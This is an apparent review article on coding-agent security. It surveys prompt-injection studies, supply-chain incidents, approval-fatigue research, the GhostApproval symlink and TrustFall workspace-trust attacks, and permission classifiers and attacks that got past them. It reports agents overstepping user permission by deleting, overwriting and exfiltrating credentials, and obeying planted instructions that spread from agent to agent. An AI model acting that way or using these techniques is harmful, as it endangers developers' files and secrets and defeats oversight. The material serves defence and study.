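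This is the clearest evidence that an attack's success depends on how it reaches the agent. A team that tested only planted documents would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks.

Commercial harnesses resisted the attacks better than the research harness, but still failed in most runs. With default settings and the Python version of the application, the attacks succeeded in 61.3% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 84.7% and 98.0% for the same models in the research harness. On both products, collecting the machine's network address and deleting the agent's execution history worked every time, while changing file permissions and adding a login key never worked.

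That resistance depended partly on how the requests were worded. After the researchers reworded them, the two attacks that had always failed succeeded in 33% to 47% of runs. Even with the original wording, zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

A live service can also continue the attack over many steps. Fu and colleagues used theirs to instruct the agent to retry a failing step 100 times, and in the runs where this worked, average token use (the amount of text the model processed) rose about 2,000-fold. The research harness didn't limit the number of steps, but a product could. In another experiment, the compromised agent wrote the harmful instruction into a new test file for the next agent to run. The instruction passed through five agents in a row with all three models tested.

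Warnings in the agent's standing instructions were a poor defense. With only a general warning about unsafe tool output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 94.7% of the attacks and GPT-5.4-mini carried out 66.0%. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these figures to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests.

The researchers don't claim that the same rates would hold in production. One small application can't represent projects with stricter access controls, and the attacker must already control a service that the victim uses. But in a company whose teams share services, one compromised team is enough to meet that second condition.

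### Attacks outside the laboratory

Three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026 involved coding agents in attacks on real projects. All three spread through software that developers install.

In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The code was meant to start the agent with a prompt to delete the developer's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the code from running, and no customer's environment changed.

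In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the automation of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, to steal a publishing token and release malicious versions of the package. A script that ran on installation gathered credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the machine and ran them with their permission checks switched off to search for valuable files. It is hard to tell how much of the damage the agents caused, because ordinary code in the same script also collected tokens.

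In February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also received OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. Cline's security advisory reports no other change to the package. OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, so the known harm was the installation of an unwanted program with broad abilities, but the attacker could have used the same access to deliver something much worse.

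Only the Cline case appears to involve indirect prompt injection. Days earlier, security researcher Adnan Khan had shown in *Clinejection* (2026) that a stranger could steer the agent that sorted Cline's issues and then reach the project's release credentials. Khan says somebody found his test material and used it against Cline. If he is right, one planted issue led to a compromised release that reached developers who had never read the issue or used the agent that sorted it.

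### From laboratory rates to real risk

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works once the hostile text has reached an agent with particular settings. Estimating how often developers are harmed would also require data on how often agents encounter such text, what each agent can access, and how often somebody notices the attack in time. None of the five studies measured these.

These rates may overstate the risk to a careful developer who reviews each command, because Liu and colleagues switched off approval and Fu and colleagues let the attacked actions run without it. The rates may also be too low for a determined attacker, who would revise a request that failed, since Liu and colleagues used only plain, undisguised wording.

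These figures are consistent with the far lower rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Attackers in the competition usually had to hide the attack as well, while Liu and colleagues planted text in files that the editors load as guidance. A security team would learn more from testing its own combination of model, harness and attack route than from choosing between the published rates.

Comparisons between products are more useful if the test conditions match. Copilot's lower rates in the 2025 tests, for example, show that the harness could prevent some attacks that the same model carried out in Cursor. But resistance to planted text would not have protected the victims of the Nx attack, because the malicious script already ran with the developer's permissions and gave the agents their instructions directly.

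## Does asking the developer for approval keep the agent safe?

An approval prompt can stop a harmful action only if the developer pays attention to it, it accurately shows what the action will do, and it appears before the action happens. Each of these conditions has failed in coding agents. Vendors can fix a misleading or late prompt with ordinary code, but it is harder to keep developers paying attention.

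### Do developers read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful developer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic contrasts it with plans for a whole task, which users reject 39% of the time, so they do push back on some questions. But they may reject a plan because its design is poor, so we can't infer from the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates how many dangerous commands they approve.

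Users' settings show more directly that many people don't want to be asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", where people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving.

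To measure how often people miss a dangerous request, Anthropic hired a research vendor, which had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, but never ran the command. Anthropic then tested the permission classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

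| Who stopped the planted command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the classifier | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

(The figures for "both" and "neither" follow from Anthropic's totals by subtraction.) The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Adding human review to the classifier would have increased the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

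About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain some of the drop.

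The study has other limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code or credentials of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the same study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team. Still, the testers stopped so few of the clearly dangerous commands that routine clicking seems unlikely to provide reliable protection.

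People did better in two independent experiments, neither of which involved coding. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Those who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people who didn't work in software. Participants who had to approve or reject every action in a simulated day stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

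However, half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, as were 7 of Yan's 18 actions, and judging requests was the participants' only job. In practice, a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts for each dangerous one while trying to finish something else. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats attention as limited. A reviewer can read each of five requests, but is likely to approve the three-hundredth out of habit.

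Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace a close look at the approval request, because a command that reads a secret or deletes data may leave no trace in the finished code.

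Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and see more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less closely.

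These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but a separate survey had similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

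### Does the prompt show what will happen?

Even a developer who reads the whole approval prompt may not know what they are approving, because a short command can run code that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

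The approval prompt can also be wrong. *GhostApproval* (July 2026), by the security company Wiz, describes an attack that worked on six coding agents. The attack uses a symbolic link, a folder entry that looks like a file but redirects to another file elsewhere on the disk.

1. The attacker publishes a repository in which an apparent settings file is really a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine.
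2. The repository's README asks for a new line in the settings file.
3. The developer asks the agent to set up the project, and the agent follows the README.
4. If the agent asks for approval, the dialog names the settings file.
5. The change goes through the link into the sensitive file, which can give the attacker a way into the machine.

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning described the settings file as a configuration file for the command shell, but the approval dialog mentioned only an edit to "project_settings.json". According to the security news site The Hacker News, the agents' approval requests showed the path they had been given, and the agents did not work out where the write would land. The site found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Two months earlier, the security company Adversa AI had published a similar attack called SymJack, which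 also worked on tools from other vendors, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build.

| Tool | What the developer saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | A prompt that named only the harmless-looking file | Anthropic disputed the flaw, but current versions show a warning |
| Augment | No dialog | No fix yet |
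| Cursor | A comparison of changes under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A dialog that named the link | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | No fix yet |

Anthropic's and Wiz's accounts differ on when Claude Code gained its warning. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Both agree that newer versions warn the developer, and Wiz confirms this for version 2.1.173 onwards.

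### What if the question comes too late?

Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer changed the file before the developer could object, and Augment never asked. Many tools let a developer undo an edit, which works well enough for ordinary changes inside a project but is much weaker protection against an attacker. A planted login key works as soon as the agent writes it, and the developer can't take back a secret that has already left the machine.

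Wiz advises vendors to have the harness work out the real destination before it shows the prompt, warn if the destination is outside the project, and write nothing until the developer agrees. This addresses both the wrong file name and the approval request that comes too late. Ordinary code can do all three steps, whatever text has influenced the model.

### Trusting a whole folder

A tool can also ask for approval too early, before the developer knows what the approval covers. Many coding tools ask for workspace trust, a single decision that the project in a folder is safe, usually made when someone opens the folder. *TrustFall* (May 2026), by the security company Adversa AI, shows how much this decision can permit in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI.

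In all four tools, a project's configuration can list MCP servers for the tool to start. An MCP server is an ordinary program that can read anything the developer's account can read, including files outside the project. In Claude Code, a malicious repository could supply both the definition of a server and a setting that approved it. Once the developer accepted the trust dialog, the server started with the developer's full privileges. The attack didn't depend on misleading the model, because the server ran before the model had done anything.

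The four dialogs gave developers different amounts of information, but all defaulted to "yes", so developers could approve a request by pressing Enter once.

| Tool | Did the dialog mention MCP servers? | Did it list each server? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off. The newer dialog asked whether the developer had created or trusted the project. It said that Claude Code could read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can reach well beyond the folder.

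Build pipelines show no approval dialog because nobody is there to answer it. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in pipelines, started a project's MCP servers automatically. If the pipeline ran on a stranger's pull request, an MCP server added in that request could read any credentials available to it.

Anthropic had already patched three related flaws between October 2025 and March 2026. One had let a project's MCP servers start before the trust dialog appeared. Anthropic declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability, and Adversa AI's report lists no fix for it. Organisations can protect themselves with centrally managed settings that a project can't override. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company has not often seen organisations use these settings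 securely.

Attackers have already used project configuration in this way. The Hacker News describes a worm called Miasma that planted configuration files for AI agents in a Microsoft Azure repository. The worm's code ran as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories in response.

A folder can also change after a developer has trusted it. Software security blogger Toni Antunovic reports in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all keep that trust in later sessions, and that all three vendors closed a report about this without fixing it. If trust does persist this way, a developer who trusts a harmless project may also be trusting whatever its contributors add later.

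### Who is responsible for a trusted folder?

In similar responses to Wiz and Adversa AI, Anthropic said that a user who accepts the trust dialog has consented to the project's full configuration, and that anything that happens afterward is outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product should prevent. In the GhostApproval case, the user had also approved the individual edit.

There is a reasonable argument for relying on the developer's approval. Developers have always taken a risk when they run code from strangers, and a coding agent can't guarantee that a project is harmless. A vendor has to draw the boundary somewhere, and it is understandable to draw it where the person who chose to download the project makes a decision.

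The researchers mainly object that the developer makes that decision without knowing what they are approving. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes, but argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside the folder, not letting a program read files elsewhere. Wiz similarly argues that in GhostApproval, a developer can't meaningfully consent to an edit when the dialog names the wrong file.

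Developers are also not entirely free to refuse approval, because they often need to examine, fix or build on a project they have no reason to trust. After Claude Code's dialog stopped offering an option to disable only MCP, a developer who wanted the agent's help with such a project had to accept everything that came with the folder. Lee and colleagues objected on similar grounds when vendors dismissed their reports.

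Anthropic's position is much stronger when the developer approves a clearly described grant of trust than when the prompt names the wrong file. The developer chooses the folder, but the vendor decides what the dialog says and can easily correct a file name. By contrast, Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability in their own products and fixed it. Amazon also assigned a vulnerability number to a flaw in which Amazon Q could load a malicious project's configuration and run commands after the developer had trusted the workspace.

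As a compromise, Adversa AI proposes keeping workspace trust but no longer letting a project's own files approve the programs that the project would start. A separate dialog would list each program, with "no" as the default. At the time of the report, Claude Code already did something similar when a project's files would have switched off approval prompts. It showed a red warning with "No, exit" as the default answer.

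### What makes approvals work better?

Sometimes even a full description of the next step would not reveal the harm, because the harm depends on earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, whom the user has approved, and nothing in the request looks wrong. The GitHub leak had the same structure.

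Their experiment compared four prompts, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
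| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People made better decisions when the prompt gave them more information, but it is unclear whether reorganising that information helped. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two prompts could have been from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The experiment also assumed that the software behind the prompt had recorded the earlier steps correctly.

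Detailed approval prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 of them would take 55 minutes, so they are practical only if there are few. This is the main argument for asking developers to make fewer, larger decisions. Routine commands can run in a sandbox without approval, and a developer can approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and line-by-line comparisons give people the most information, while the most common prompt in real products shows only a single-line command.

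Approving a plan also has a weakness, because the agent usually reads more text afterward, and an instruction planted in that text may lead it to do something else. The approval then protects the developer only if the harness blocks actions outside the plan. A system that uses information-flow control can ask the developer to endorse a piece of data instead of an action.

Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts do not by themselves lead to better decisions. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group stopped a smaller share of the unrequested activity than people who had to approve each action, by about 20 percentage points. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked about an action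 outside the task, they approved it two times in three. Such rules save attention only if people are willing to choose "allow" or "never" for some actions in advance.

It also needs to be clear what a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. They also recommend showing whether an action can be reversed, so that developers can focus on those that can't.

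Some products now show developers a model's assessment of a request, which may make the human check less valuable. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a person who reads the model's verdict first no longer judges independently. A developer who sees "low risk" beside a command may miss the same danger the model missed. Ghanem also argues that organisations should measure how well human oversight works instead of assuming it does. A team could occasionally plant a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many people approve it.

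## Can a second model approve actions in the developer's place?

Unlike a developer, a permission classifier doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers it stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. But it is a probabilistic defence, and its errors depend heavily on what information the harness gives it and whether anyone is trying to fool it.

### How auto mode decides

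Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. When the agent proposes a tool call, it goes through up to four steps, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

1. Fixed rules in ordinary code allow tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with commands the user has already permitted. Auto mode suspends very broad user rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
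2. The harness allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Here the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the fast filter flags the call, the classifier receives the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason before answering. This second answer is final.

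Most calls pass the fast filter, so the slower check runs only occasionally. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that by August the classifier ran on Sonnet 5 when the agent used Opus 5.

The classifier's instructions include more than 20 rules on what to block, from mass deletion of cloud storage to switching off logs. They also define what counts as consent. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In August Anthropic described an additional category of hard denials, which covers actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

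When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the session is unattended, nobody is there to approve actions, so the harness ends it.

### What the classifier can't see

The harness gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's commentary, because an agent could argue that a dangerous step is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it. It also leaves out tool results, because planted instructions usually enter there. If a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a website, the classifier receives the resulting command but not the file. The command would send secrets somewhere the user didn't mention, which is enough reason to block it.

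When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Withholding tool results deprives the classifier of information it sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job on a shared computer, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a list or invented it. The classifier can assess a script that the agent wrote, because the text appears in an earlier tool call, but it can't see the text of a script that came with the repository. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts separately, such as whether a repository that the agent is trying to send code to is public.

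The main agent still reads every tool result, so a separate scan checks those results for planted instructions. If something looks suspicious, the scan adds a warning to the agent's context but still passes the result on. To succeed, a planted instruction must therefore steer the agent, despite any warning, into making a tool call that the classifier accepts as consistent with the user's request.

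This design gives the user's messages a lot of authority. *Ajar* (2026), an academic study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call it presented when the user's input contained the instruction to make that call. A developer who pastes a stranger's bug report into the prompt may therefore give the stranger's instructions the same authority as their own. The same problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. Auto mode checks the task before the first agent delegates it and reviews the second agent's actions when it finishes.

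### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reads, edits inside the project, and commands covered by the user's narrower rules | Anything that the sandbox and approval settings already allow |
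| What the reviewing model receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results |
| What the harness withholds | The agent's messages and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Can the reviewer look things up? | It relies on the facts that the harness supplies | It can make read-only checks, but rarely does |
| What happens after repeated blocks | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

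OpenAI's reviewer can use tool results to check where a job's name came from, but those results can also contain an instruction planted for the reviewer. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped for the user.

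A wrong approval is serious in Codex because the approved command can run outside the sandbox. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with a malicious software package. The reviewer approved the installation, and the package's code then ran with the user's full privileges.

### How often do classifiers fail in ordinary work?

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026:

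| What Anthropic measured | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but miss rates rose to around three times those of the fast filter. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

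In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when destructive deletion and data tampering were included, though the researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. They don't give the number of cases, and their test sets differ from Anthropic's, so the figures can't be used to rank the two products.

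Ambiguous requests are much harder. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to do things like cancel old jobs or delete stale branches. The user's own items sat beside similar ones that the agent had no permission to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

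Fifty-one of those 115 were edits to project files, which auto mode never sends to the classifier. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. This gap matters most in projects where such a file controls a live system. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues designed the benchmark to be difficult and warn against comparing its results directly with Anthropic's 17%. Their results still show that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user specifies what the agent may do.

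Evidence from real use is more favourable. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

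Some users limit the remaining risk themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he still checks each tool call by hand when a session can change production infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands.

### Two tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell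 from 12% to 7%, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each against every model, using July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex.

| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypassPermissions | 0.09% on average |
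| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full access | 19.03% |

The zero for auto mode is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and attacks succeeded about 69% less often with it than with Full access. The test therefore provides stronger evidence that a reviewing model can help in Codex than in Claude Code, even though Claude Code had the better result.

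The comparison between the two companies also needs caution. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% is for an earlier version. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to a browser through its own software, without the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. The harms included financial fraud and credential phishing, which are not typical of coding work. However, the attacks were new to all the models in the table, since Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

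Ten runs of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. If we count scenarios instead of runs, zero successful attacks in 72 is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### Attacks designed for these products

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed that both products could run hostile code while reviewing a repository for security problems. The researchers copied an open-source library and added files that made a hostile program look like part of the project's security checks. When the user asked for a security review, the agent treated the program as a useful tool and ran it without asking for approval.

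The attack worked in Claude Code's auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex with Auto-review and GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't have to change it for the others. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed that something about the files didn't fit, but ran the program anyway. The brief reports repeated successes but no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The attack runs code but doesn't try to break out of a sandbox. Auto-review doesn't examine commands that stay inside Codex's sandbox, so the sandbox has to contain any damage they do.

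The attack was outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies. The institute contacted them anyway, and neither its brief nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a reply. The institute recommends keeping untrusted data away from any agent that can run arbitrary code, which would rule out most work with outside packages. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told the magazine that the real mistake is combining untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment with only a classifier as protection. His advice is more practical because a team can move the work to a less sensitive environment and keep using the agent.

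When Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results in August, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to prompt injection. He doubted that any version could stop a package whose documentation recommends a second, malicious package as a normal part of running the tests.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a request to summarise a web page led the agent through several reasonable-looking steps until it ran the attacker's code. The agent refused to run a program that the website supplied, as Rehberger had planned for. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five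 runs, and two other versions succeeded in three of five and four of five. Fifteen runs are too few to give a precise success rate, but they are enough to show that the attack can work repeatedly.

In a few runs the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but Willison notes that auto mode blocked the clean-up command. He accepts a reader's objection that this wasn't a classic prompt injection because the agent never followed an instruction from the website, so a scan for planted instructions may have had nothing to find.

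Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and said it wasn't a security guarantee. OpenAI takes a similar position on Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

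Trajectory Labs' test didn't include Rehberger's attack, so the attack doesn't contradict the test's result of zero. The test measured an average over a fixed set of attacks, which can't rule out that an attacker will succeed by revising an attack until it works. An average is much more useful for predicting an agent's own mistakes, because nobody is choosing those mistakes to get past the classifier. The case for permission classifiers is therefore stronger for overeager actions than for attacks, as long as the test set resembles the user's own work.

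### Checking what a command does

In both the AI Now attack and Willison's example, the command looks harmless, but the code it starts does the damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a project. The same command can delete temporary files in one repository and the source code in another, depending on a file that it reads. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

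Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, and switches off network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which network connections it attempts.
3. It gives a reviewing model a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
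4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither. The gap was smaller on a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with other systems.

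The researchers who built Caper also built the 102-task benchmark, which focuses on the kind of hidden effect that Caper can observe. They ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier from other companies, so the auto mode results don't measure the product Anthropic ships. A command may also do nothing suspicious on its first run but leave behind something that causes harm later. Caper's reviewer has instructions to look for such delayed effects, but it may not recognise them.

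Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't get back data that has left the machine, so it switches off the network during the trial run. The reviewer can safely wait for the evidence only because the container limits what the command can do in the meantime.

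## How is a coding agent isolated, and what does isolation cost?

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, regardless of what its model outputs. Approval prompts and permission classifiers stop a harmful action only if a person or a model identifies it as harmful. If the agent's environment cannot connect to an attacker's server, an attempt to send data there fails even if it goes undetected.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary set-up instructions. One step told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. A classifier that checks actions against the user's request could not detect anything unusual, because the request came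 from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented this.

Better models make such failures rarer, but an agent with wider access can do more damage when it does fail. Isolation caps that damage.

### Why does an agent need both file and network limits?

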